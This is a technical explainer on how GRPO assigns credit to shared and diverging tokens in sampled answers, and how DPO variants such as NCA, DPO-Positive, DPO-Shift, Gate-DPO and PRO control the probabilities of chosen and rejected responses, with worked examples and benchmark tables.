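An answer's ratio is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO stops rewarding a rise once a ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and stops rewarding a fall once it drops below 1 − ε, where ε is often 0.2. (In practice, it applies these limits to each token separately. This makes no difference to the first update, when every ratio is 1.)

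The table shows the advantages in a group of eight.

| Correct answers | Each correct answer | Each incorrect answer | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | – | 0 | 0 |

The total downward push always equals the total upward push, and both are largest when half the answers are correct. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more relative weight to very hard and very easy questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports a simulation with 6,000 questions in which GRPO raised the success rate on the quarter that were hardest at the start to 99%, compared with 88% for a version without the division.

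In a group of one correct and one incorrect answer, GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of +1 and the incorrect one −1, so it moves the parameters in the same direction as a first DPO step on that pair. In later steps, DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while GRPO's disappears only when the model's new answers are all correct or all incorrect.

### An opening shared by correct and incorrect answers

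Suppose a group has one correct and three incorrect answers, and all four start with the same sentence. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.732, and each incorrect answer has −0.577. On each token of that sentence, the four updates act on the same probability in the same context, so they add exactly, to 1.732 − 3 × 0.577 = 0.

Now suppose the group also contains four answers with a different opening. The total training signal on the first opening then depends on how well those four answers score.

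| Correct answers among the other four | Group's success rate | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Total push on the shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.51 |
| 1 | 25% | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 2 | 37.5% | +1.29 | −0.77 | −1.03 |
| 4 | 62.5% | +0.77 | −1.29 | −3.10 |

The shared opening leads to a correct answer 25% of the time. GRPO raises its probability if the group as a whole does worse than that and lowers it if the group does better. In general, the total push on a shared opening is

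number of answers that share it × (their average reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation.

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an answer, not just its outcome. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove in general that GRPO acts as if such a model had given each shared opening the average reward of its continuations. The proof assumes that training uses each batch for only one update and that the loss averages over all the tokens in the group.

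When the pushes on a shared opening total zero, its probability is left unchanged, which is right for an opening that is no better or worse than the alternatives. This answers part of a common criticism, made in *DaGRPO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), that opposing pushes on shared tokens cancel useful signals and make the model unlearn valid patterns that appeared in failed answers. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction that raises average reward fastest. The theorem weights each token by how much better than average the answers that follow from it are. The total push on a shared opening estimates this weight, though with a lot of noise when only a few answers share the opening.

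Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems to see how often answers share an opening. In all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers, some answers shared an opening that the rest did not. A group counts even if those answers share only one extra token, so the figure doesn't show that most of the text overlapped. The overlap grew considerably during training.

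#### When fair credit holds back the best answer

Sullivan and Koller also identify a weakness in GRPO, which can make an opening less likely even when the best answer starts with it. Suppose six answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the first three share an opening. The opening's average reward is 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO makes it less likely. This is correct for the current model, which usually continues that opening badly. But GRPO also makes the later tokens of the best answer more likely, so the opening could become the better choice if the model kept using it long enough to learn to continue it well.

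They tested this with GPT-2 small on a task with four left-or-right choices. One path earned a reward of 1, paths that began the same way earned a negative reward, and all others earned 0.7. By the end of training, GRPO took the best path between 0% and 40% of the time, depending on the settings. A modified version, λ-GRPO, which divides each token's contribution to the update by the number of answers that share the token, took the best path 36% to 75% of the time.

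The division weakens the push on the opening but doesn't change its direction, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that it only reduces the problem. The division also departs from the policy gradient, which gives a common opening more weight because it affects more answers. λ-GRPO's average score across five mathematics benchmarks was 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points higher than GRPO's in three of four comparisons and 0.2 points lower in the fourth.

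### How length weighting breaks the sum

The original GRPO first averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. Each token's weight in the update is therefore its answer's advantage divided by the answer's length. Xie and colleagues show that a token shared by two answers gets the sum of the two quotients, so the weight of a shared opening depends on the lengths of its continuations as well as on their success.

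The table uses the earlier group of one correct and three incorrect answers, which all share an opening. That opening can't explain why only one answer is correct, so the updates to its probability should sum to zero.

| Tokens in the correct answer | Tokens in each incorrect answer | Total advantage on the opening | Total of advantage divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | +0.012 |
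| 300 | 100 | 0 | −0.012 |

Dividing by answer length can reverse the push on a shared opening. In the first row of the earlier table, the opening succeeds twice as often as the group as a whole and gets a push of +1.51. Dividing by length makes that push negative if the opening's correct answer is more than 2.33 times as long as each of its three incorrect answers.

Averaging over all the tokens in the group keeps the sum exact, but if the incorrect answers are twice as long as the correct ones, their tokens have twice the total weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this a bias in *Balanced Aggregation*. The policy gradient has the same property, because a longer answer's log-probability is a sum of more terms, but lopsided updates can still make training less stable. Their alternative averages over the tokens of correct and incorrect answers separately. It doesn't restore the exact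 sum, and in the table above it would push the opening in the same directions as dividing by length does.

They compared the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks at the end of training.

| Model | Training data | Average within each answer | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
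| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The only rule that gives shared openings the right credit did worst in three of the four settings, so its advantage on openings seems to matter less than its other effects on training.

### After the answers diverge

Once two answers differ by a single token, every later token has a different context. The training signals on later text therefore no longer add exactly, even if the answers contain identical sentences, and they interact only through the model's shared parameters.

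Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, estimate how strongly. To first order, a token's log-probability changes in proportion to a sum over every token in the batch, in which each term is an advantage times a gradient inner product. Considering only the last layer, they split this inner product into two factors. One is the inner product of the hidden states. The other, when the same token appears in two places with probabilities p and q, is

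(1 − p) × (1 − q).

This factor is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and 0.0001 if both are 0.99. It is usually close to zero for two different tokens. Answers therefore interfere mainly where they contain the same token and the model gave it a probability well below 1 both times.

To check this, Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from an update and measured the effect on another token's log-probability. Tokens that met both conditions had been raising it in about 75% of cases, compared with 50% for randomly chosen tokens.

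Such interference is common. The probabilities of nearly half of all tokens moved in the opposite direction from their answer's advantage, and the proportions that rose and fell were almost the same in correct and incorrect answers. Training on correct answers alone removed most of this interference.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the interference is useful. Updates to patterns that appear equally in correct and incorrect answers cancel, while patterns more common in correct answers gain probability, so the model learns which tokens matter without a separate reward for each one. To test this, they estimated each token's value by sampling continuations from it. In both correct and incorrect answers, tokens that gained probability had higher values on average than tokens that lost it.

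This extends the argument about shared openings, but it is less certain because the same word can be right in one context and wrong in another. When the opening is identical, the pushes all act on the same choice. The results show that the updates favour better tokens on average, but many individual updates could still be wrong.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng and colleagues looked for harm from these interactions. They use "lazy likelihood displacement" to mean that the log-probability of correct answers falls, or barely rises, after training that should raise it.

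They measured the effect one question at a time. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and they kept the question only if some answers were correct and some incorrect. They then applied a single GRPO update, recorded the average change in the correct answers' log-probability, and reset the model so that training on one question couldn't affect the result for another. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition problems from the MATH data set, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the harder AIME problems.

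In the DeepSeek model, the correct answers lost probability on a significant portion of the questions. In the other two models, they barely gained probability on many questions. Setting all negative advantages to zero made the gains much larger, often several times as large on the questions where GRPO had helped least. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, though, correct answers to some questions gained less with this change.

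Gains were smallest on questions whose failed answers were nearly correct. On a question about the number of odd primes below 30, one failed answer correctly picks out the primes from its list of odd numbers, but the list ends at 27, so the answer misses 29 and counts 8 primes instead of 9. GRPO penalizes all of the answer's steps equally. Another failed answer was correct but in the wrong format.

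#### Larger gains without better accuracy

The much larger likelihood gains from positive-only training did not make the model more accurate. After full training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the positive-only model averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for GRPO. One AIME question accounts for half of this 1.3-point gap, so the result is weak evidence that downward pushes improve accuracy. The same team's *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) reports that even training with downward pushes alone improved moderately on the base model.

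Cheng and colleagues have a plausible explanation. They found that positive-only updates mostly raise the probability of formatting and template tokens, which correct and incorrect answers share. A correct answer's log-probability can therefore rise a lot just because its formatting becomes more predictable. GRPO cancels much of that increase and shifts the update towards words that carry the reasoning, so a small rise under GRPO is not good evidence of harm by itself, though a fall is more worrying.

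#### Sparing the tokens that resemble correct answers

Deng and colleagues propose a fix based on a score called the negative token hidden reward (NTHR). For each token in an incorrect answer, the score sums that token's interactions with all the tokens in the correct answers, using hidden states and prediction errors much as Cheng and colleagues do. The method weakens or removes the downward push on tokens that score above a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the correct answers support one another.

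In the single-update test, removing these pushes increased the correct answers' gains on every question, and increased them more than sparing the same number of random tokens did. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks after full training runs.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
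| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

NTHR did better in all five comparisons, which suggests a real but modest benefit. The individual gains are uncertain because some benchmarks are small. For the 3-billion-parameter model, five more correct answers on one 40-question benchmark account for the whole average gain.

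NTHR can also give an opening too much credit. In the example with one correct and three incorrect answers, if NTHR removes all the penalties on the shared opening, the total push on it rises from 0 to +1.73, even though the opening is no better than average. NTHR is easier to justify for text after the answers diverge, where the pushes don't add up to a precise estimate of how good the text is.

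### Removing answers that are too similar

Xie and colleagues attribute GRPO's instability to correct and incorrect answers being too similar. In DaGRPO, GPT-4o grades each answer from 1 to 10, taking its reasoning into account. A correct answer stays in the update only if it scores at least 3 points above the best incorrect one, and an incorrect answer stays only if it scores at least 3 points below the worst correct one. DaGRPO also adds answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

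The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. LUFFY is an existing method that adds answers from a stronger model without filtering.

| Method | Filters similar answers | Adds stronger model's answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | No | 44.1% |
| DaGRPO, filtering only | Yes | No | 45.9% |
| LUFFY | No | Yes | 47.1% |
| DaGRPO | Yes | Yes | 48.8% |

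The full method beats GRPO by 4.7 points, but filtering seems to contribute less than 2 of them. Even that gain doesn't confirm that filtering helps by reducing gradient conflict, because GPT-4o's grades give the method information that GRPO lacks, such as which correct answers rest on faulty reasoning. The formula for gradient conflict also covers only tokens with identical preceding text, in the openings that answers share, whereas the filter removes whole answers.

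Xie and colleagues present GRPO's gradient norms, which reached about 10¹⁰ in their runs, as further evidence of conflict. However, Cheng and colleagues show that when answers to the same question have overlapping gradients, their opposing advantages reduce the norm of the combined update. Conflict on shared tokens therefore can't explain norms this large by itself.

### Collapse in search agents

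The most serious failures occur in models that learn to use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by writing queries and reading the results. With GRPO, the reward of all four models collapsed to zero within 300 steps.

The log-probability of correct answers gave an early warning. In the run the paper describes in most detail, it first stayed flat and then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120, while the reward was still rising. After about step 120, it dropped sharply and the gradients surged. When the team repeated the single-update test at different stages of training, one update between steps 120 and 140 lowered the log-probability of correct answers on more than half of the questions.

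They attribute this to incorrect answers that contain good searches. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect answers began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's query. The probability of the first query fell faster than that of the text after it.

Something besides shared openings must contribute to this decline. Suppose five of ten answers are correct and all five begin with the good query, as do three of the five incorrect ones. The advantages are +1 and −1, so if the wording is identical, the net push on the query is 5 − 3 = +2 and it should become more likely. Other possible causes include interactions between differently worded queries and large gradients from improbable incorrect answers. The paper's theory allows for both, and predicts the most damage when incorrect answers are improbable and have hidden states similar to those of correct answers.

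To prevent the collapse, the researchers added a penalty that applies when an update lowers the total log-probability of a query or other action in an answer with a non-negative advantage. The penalty affects only the tokens that lost probability. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. With the penalty, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter base model and 48.3% for the instruction-tuned one, compared with 35.0% and 39.6% for the best checkpoints before collapse in earlier work.

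The penalty is a useful remedy, but these results don't prove that displacement caused the collapse. Penalizing falling probabilities also keeps the model closer to its previous version, which could stabilize training even if something else caused the collapse. Other researchers attribute the collapse to numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. Deng and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate the value of each partial answer, stays comparatively stable on the same task.

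### Whether finer credit is worth its cost

GRPO gives every step in an answer the same credit. Mishra and colleagues call this a fundamental failure, because a single answer's reward can't separate the decisive step from filler. They are right about a single answer, but across many answers, training raises the probability of a step that usually leads to success more often than it lowers it. Part of the problem is therefore noise, which more samples reduce.

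Several methods credit the steps of an answer separately. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes one called VPPO, which uses a process reward model to find the first error in a failed answer. VPPO then rewards the steps before the error and penalizes only the rest.

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such credit is worth the tokens it requires, using 1,668 training runs on six models of up to 4 billion parameters. Their main method cuts each answer at five points and samples four continuations from each point. A segment's credit is the change in the success rate from its start to its end.

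The table compares this method with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using held-out MATH problems.

| What the two methods have in common | Step-by-step credit compared with GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Tokens generated | −14.3 points |

Step-by-step credit makes each update more effective than GRPO's uniform credit does. But the extra continuations used 91% of the generated tokens, leaving enough for only 50 updates, compared with 584 for GRPO. Sampling fewer continuations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. None of the four variants Singh and colleagues tested beat GRPO in the same training time.

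A change that took less compute worked better. Before generating any answers, they predicted the model's success rate on each candidate question and trained mostly on questions with predicted rates closest to 50%, where a group is most likely to contain both correct and incorrect answers. With the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

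## Losses that fix absolute probabilities as well as differences

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so for a given margin it has the same value whether both responses have gained or lost probability. Several later losses also constrain the absolute probabilities. Most of them stop the chosen response from losing probability, but few push down harder on a rejected response that has gained probability. The losses that set a level for every response can also raise the probability of a poor response that has fallen below its level. In benchmark tests, fixing levels has helped most with mathematics problems and less with general instructions.

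### Giving each response its own level

Chen and colleagues designed a companion to InfoNCA called NCA (noise contrastive alignment). In InfoNCA's guessing game, a player picks the best model's response from a list. In NCA's game, the player sees a single response with its rating and guesses whether the best model or the reference model wrote it, when both are equally likely. The odds in favour of the best model are

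best probability / reference probability = e^(r/tau) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r/tau) over the reference model's responses. Z no longer cancels, because there is no second response to compare with. The model therefore has to learn how much more or less likely each response should become, and not just how the responses compare.

In practice, the K candidates provide the estimate of Z, and the loss is

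loss = −Σ [target share × log σ(score) + (1/K) × log σ(−score)].

The first term raises a response's score and the second lowers it. Differentiating gives

net push = target share × σ(−score) − σ(score)/K.

Since σ(score)/σ(−score) equals e^score, the push is positive exactly when e^score is below K times the target share. The table shows where the scores of the usual four responses settle at tau = 2 if the scores can move independently. With beta = 1, the third column is also each response's final probability divided by its reference probability.

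| Rating | Target share | K × target share | Final score under NCA | Final score under InfoNCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.575 | 2.30 | +0.83 | +1.5 plus any constant |
| 7 | 0.349 | 1.40 | +0.33 | +1.0 plus the same constant |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.19 | −1.67 | −1.0 plus the same constant |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.11 | −2.17 | −1.5 plus the same constant |

NCA also raises a low-rated response whose probability has fallen too far. If the response rated 2 drops to 0.05 times its reference probability, NCA pushes it up by 0.015. As with InfoNCA, this is a correction only if the developer wants the trade-off between ratings and closeness to the reference model that tau and beta set. NCA doesn't adjust for lists in which every response is poor either. For responses rated 3, 2, 1 and 1, the final ratios to the reference probabilities are 1.71, 1.04, 0.63 and 0.63, so the responses rated 3 and 2 become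 more likely.

For a preference pair, tau approaches zero. NCA then pushes the chosen response toward e^score = 2 and always pushes the rejected response down, though less strongly as its score falls. At the start of training, NCA's pushes are +0.25 on the chosen response and −0.25 on the rejected one, half the size of DPO's but in the same directions. Shared parameters can therefore lower the chosen response's probability at first, just as in DPO. The losses differ once that probability has fallen. When the chosen response scores −0.5 and the rejected one scores −1.5, DPO's pushes are +0.27 and −0.27, while NCA's are +0.43 and −0.09.

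### How NCA compares with DPO

Chen and colleagues found that chosen responses gained probability under NCA and lost it under DPO. The clearest benefit was in reasoning. They trained two models on *UltraInteract*, a set of paired solutions to reasoning problems, and averaged scores across eight benchmarks of reasoning, coding and mathematics.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
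| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

Three sets of arithmetic word problems account for nearly all of NCA's 10-point lead over DPO on the smaller model, and DPO did better on one of the two coding tests. On the larger model, NCA raised the average score by only 1.6 points, so most of its lead there comes from DPO lowering the average.

On general instructions, the advantage mostly disappears. After training on *UltraFeedback*, NCA scored higher than DPO on MT-bench (7.52 against 7.34) but slightly lower on AlpacaEval (90.3% against 90.6%). Human judges preferred NCA's answers to DPO's 59.4% of the time. InfoNCA, which doesn't fix absolute probabilities, beat NCA on both benchmarks. Guo and colleagues also got mixed results. NCA trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (17.2% against 18.4%) but led on MT-bench (6.03 against 5.52) and on IFEval, a set of instructions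 that a program can check (26.4% against 19.2%).

Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, where good responses are rare and the chosen one is often the correct answer. They suggest DPO for tasks such as summarization, where the data show only which of two responses people preferred.

### A penalty when the chosen response falls

DPO-Positive, the loss proposed in *Smaug*, leaves DPO unchanged until the chosen response drops below its reference probability. As *Rethinking DPO* writes it, the loss is

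loss = −log σ(chosen score − rejected score − λ × max(0, −chosen score)).

When the chosen score is negative, the upward push on it is 1 + λ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected score. For the earlier pair, with squared gradient norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, a DPO step changes the chosen and rejected log-probabilities by −1 and −4, in multiples of C. With λ = 5, a step taken while the chosen response is below its reference probability changes them by +19 and +21. Once the chosen response rises above its reference probability, the penalty switches off and both log-probabilities start falling again. If the steps are small, the penalty is active about one step in 20, so the chosen response stays near its reference probability while the rejected log-probability falls by an average of 2.75 per step.

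An experiment in *Rethinking DPO* fits this pattern. The researchers trained a small network on four prompts with four possible responses each. DPO-Positive stopped the chosen responses from losing probability, but one of these responses gained hardly any, and some unlisted responses became more likely.

The penalty does nothing when the probabilities of both responses have risen, so it can't prevent that failure. The loss also still approaches zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, even if the chosen response's probability doesn't increase. *Rethinking DPO* also objects that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability is near zero. This is overstated, because the penalty starts pushing that probability up more strongly as soon as it falls below its value under the reference model.

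A permanent likelihood term, like the one in CPO, has the opposite problem, because it can dominate the update. The researchers trained Qwen 0.5B for 100 passes on 1% of *UltraFeedback*. DPO with such a term drove the chosen responses' probabilities towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference, while DPO-Positive kept it close.

### Scaling down the rejected score

A simpler repair multiplies the rejected score by a number f between 0 and 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use the loss

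loss = −log σ(chosen score − f × rejected score).

The downward push is then f times as strong as the upward one. For the same pair of gradients, one step has these effects, in units of the learning rate times the upward push.

| f | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1.0 | −4.0 | +3.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | −3.1 | +2.6 |
| 0.7 | +0.5 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
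| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Lowering f helps raise the chosen response's probability but slows the growth of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. If f is too low, the rejected response's probability rises too. Yang and colleagues prove the general trade-off for one training step. Compared with DPO, the chosen log-probability gains an amount proportional to (1 − f) × a·b, and the gap changes by an amount proportional to (1 − f) × (a·b − ‖b‖²), where a and b are the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. The second amount is usually negative, which means the gap grows less than it would under DPO.

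They measured both quantities for Llama 3 8B on held-out *UltraFeedback* pairs before preference training. The inner product a·b was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, and a·b − ‖b‖² was negative for 81.7%. A DPO step changes the rejected log-probability in proportion to a·b − ‖b‖², so for about 18% of these pairs, a small step on that pair alone would raise the rejected log-probability. A joint rise may therefore be common among individual pairs even if it is unusual as an average trend.

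In full training runs, a lower f raised the probability of chosen responses but made the model rank fewer pairs correctly. Values above 1 can make training fail. For example, at f = 1.05, Llama 3 soon produced unreadable text.

### Limiting the push on unlikely responses

The bounded loss in *Rethinking DPO* limits how much the rejected response can contribute to the margin. It replaces that response's current probability with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities:

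loss = −log σ(chosen score − beta × log(λ × rejected ratio + 1 − λ)),

where the rejected ratio is the response's current probability divided by its reference probability. With λ = 0.5 and beta = 0.1, even driving that ratio to zero adds only 0.07 to the margin, so any further improvement has to come from the chosen response.

If the loss never rises, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability. The expression inside σ starts at zero and can't become negative without raising the loss, so the chosen score must be at least beta × log(1 − λ). This proof covers a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss for one pair rises, so the minimum is not guaranteed for every pair.

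The drawback is that the model soon learns little from the rejected response. With λ = 0.5, the push on that response starts at 50% of the push on the chosen one and falls to about 5% once the rejected response is 20 times less likely than at the start. In a 100-token response, this happens when the average token's probability drops by only 3%.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. IFEval scores average four measures of accuracy, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

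| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded loss | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The bounded loss did best in every column. However, the researchers ran each setting only once, and with IFEval's 541 prompts, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

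#### A gate for each response

Mouiche and Bahi vary the strength of the downward push from pair to pair. Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected log-ratio by

gate = σ(50 × (average token probability − 0.1)),

using the geometric average over the rejected response's tokens. The gate is close to 1 for ordinary responses and close to 0 for very unlikely ones. It also slows the growth of the margin, so the chosen response keeps a strong upward push for longer. A second version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities instead of the average.

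Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls scores towards fixed targets. The table extends earlier results for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogue data. It shows changes in log-probability, including for responses unrelated to the prompt's preference pair.

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
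| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

Gate-DPO raised the probability of chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two data sets. Under DPO, the changes ranged from −11.90 to +1.13. With LLaMA-7B on the dialogue data, however, Gate-DPO also raised the probability of rejected responses slightly, by 0.08, whereas DPO lowered it by 0.88.

The gate depends on how unlikely the rejected response is, not on whether the chosen response has become less likely. For example, a 100-token rejected response with a log-probability of −42 has an average token probability of 0.66, and the gate wouldn't start to close until that log-probability approached −230. Gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons with their ungated counterparts, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, so the evidence that gating improves answers is weak.

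*ACPO* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, also weakens the rejected term. In its experiments, the scores of chosen responses stayed fairly steady, while under DPO they rose briefly and then declined.

#### Fading pushes in both directions

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) change the gradient on each token instead of the margin in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*. When training lowers a token's log-probability, the gradient on its logit has size 1 − p, which grows as the token's probability p falls. In their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss, the gradient for a token below its reference probability q has size p × (1 − q)/q, which shrinks as p falls. If q is 0.2, it shrinks from 0.8 at the start, when p is also 0.2, to 0.08 at p = 0.02, where the ordinary gradient would be 0.98.

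This keeps the probabilities of rejected responses from collapsing and doesn't require paired responses. But the same formula applies to tokens in preferred responses. A preferred token that has dropped to a tenth of its reference probability gets only a tenth of its original upward push, so the loss does little to reverse the drop.

### Restoring the comparisons with unlisted responses

Guo and colleagues base their repair on the split of the DPO loss into a preference part and a regularizing part. For one pair, the split follows from the identity log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, where m is the margin:

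−log σ(m) = −m/2 − ½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The first part of the loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down with constant strength. The second part is a regularizer that is smallest when the two scores are equal and doesn't depend on which response was preferred. Because the regularizer needs no preference labels, it can also compare responses in the preference data with responses outside it, which fixes the absolute probabilities of the responses in the data.

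Comparing every possible response is impossible, so PRO (Proximalized Preference Optimization) treats all unlisted responses as one "hyper response". The probability of the hyper response is 1 minus the total probability of the listed ones, so computing it takes almost no extra work. In the version for pairs, the loss also compares each listed response with the hyper response and labels these comparisons as ties.

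Long listed responses have almost no probability, so the hyper response's score stays near zero. Adding a tie between it and a listed response therefore only pulls the listed response's score towards zero. If the data and the added comparisons have equal weight (η = 0.5 in the paper's notation), the scores settle at +0.53 for the chosen response and −0.53 for the rejected one. With beta = 0.1 and starting log-probabilities of −40 and −42, the final log-probabilities are −34.7 and −47.3.

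This fixes the absolute probability of both listed responses, but PRO can't control how probability moves among the unlisted ones. Guo and colleagues argue that this matters little because most unlisted responses start out extremely unlikely. The argument is weaker for the refusal experiment described earlier, in which training made many similar harmful answers more likely at once.

When Pythia-6.9B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data with beta at 0.1, responses became much longer and the win rate fell sharply under DPO, while both stayed stable under PRO. With Mistral 7B on *UltraFeedback*, PRO for pairs scored 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 29.0% on IFEval, higher than DPO and NCA on both. These scores are each method's best over several values of beta, so they may slightly overstate performance.

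*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) fixes the absolute probabilities with a term that conserves the pair's total probability. In the example above, if the total were conserved exactly, the chosen response could become at most 14% more likely, because it could gain only the probability that the rejected response had. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance from the reference model.

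### The same margin under seven losses

The three later states in the report's first table all have a margin of 1, so DPO treats them alike. The next table gives the net pushes on the chosen and rejected scores in each state, with beta = 0.1. The settings are λ = 5 for DPO-Positive, f = 0.75 for DPO-Shift, λ = 0.5 for the bounded loss and η = 0.5 for PRO. For Gate-DPO, the rejected response has 20 tokens. For PRO, the labelled pair has the same weight as in DPO.

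| Loss | Chosen up, rejected down | Both down | Both up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.27, −0.27 | +0.27, −0.27 | +0.27, −0.27 |
| NCA | +0.18, −0.16 | +0.43, −0.09 | −0.15, −0.27 |
| DPO-Positive | +0.27, −0.27 | +4.91, −0.82 | +0.27, −0.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +0.31, −0.23 | +0.35, −0.26 | +0.26, −0.19 |
| Bounded loss | +0.43, about 0 | +0.61, about 0 | +0.26, −0.23 |
| Gate-DPO | +0.39, −0.11 | +0.58, −0.06 | +0.26, −0.22 |
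| PRO | +0.17, +0.11 | +0.51, +0.37 | −0.27, −0.37 |

When both responses have become less probable, all six alternatives push the chosen one up harder than DPO does. When both have become more probable, only NCA and PRO push both back down. The other four still raise the chosen response, which can also raise the rejected one through shared parameters. These four therefore offer little extra protection to a developer mainly concerned about a harmful response becoming more likely.

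A drawback of PRO's protection is that it can raise the rejected score, which pairwise NCA never does. PRO raises it in the first two states because it is below its level of −0.53.

### Changing the optimizer

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but change how the weights are updated. Sharpness-aware minimization is meant to find weights around which the loss stays low. Each step first moves the weights a small distance, rho, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Luo and colleagues make this first move only in the last layer's weights, which adds 2% to 3% to the training time instead of nearly doubling it.

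Their theory covers one-token responses with fixed hidden states, the same setting in which Ren and Sutherland analysed squeezing. In this setting, the method changes how lowering one token's probability affects the others. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, an uncorrected step against the least likely token raises the most likely token to 0.648. With a correction coefficient of 1, it would rise only to 0.632, and the probabilities of the second and third tokens would fall less.

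However, the coefficient used in practice is far smaller than 1. It equals rho times the length of the hidden state, divided by the length of the logit gradient. With the best-performing rho of 0.0001 and a hidden state of length 100, the coefficient in this example would be less than 0.01. The correction to squeezing may therefore not explain the whole benefit.

In runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the log-probability of chosen responses, slowed its decline for rejected ones, and kept the model's most confident response from becoming more likely. With Mistral 7B, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from DPO's 19.0% to 23.1%, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.1% to 13.9%. With rho set to 0.01, Pythia performed worse than it did with ordinary DPO.

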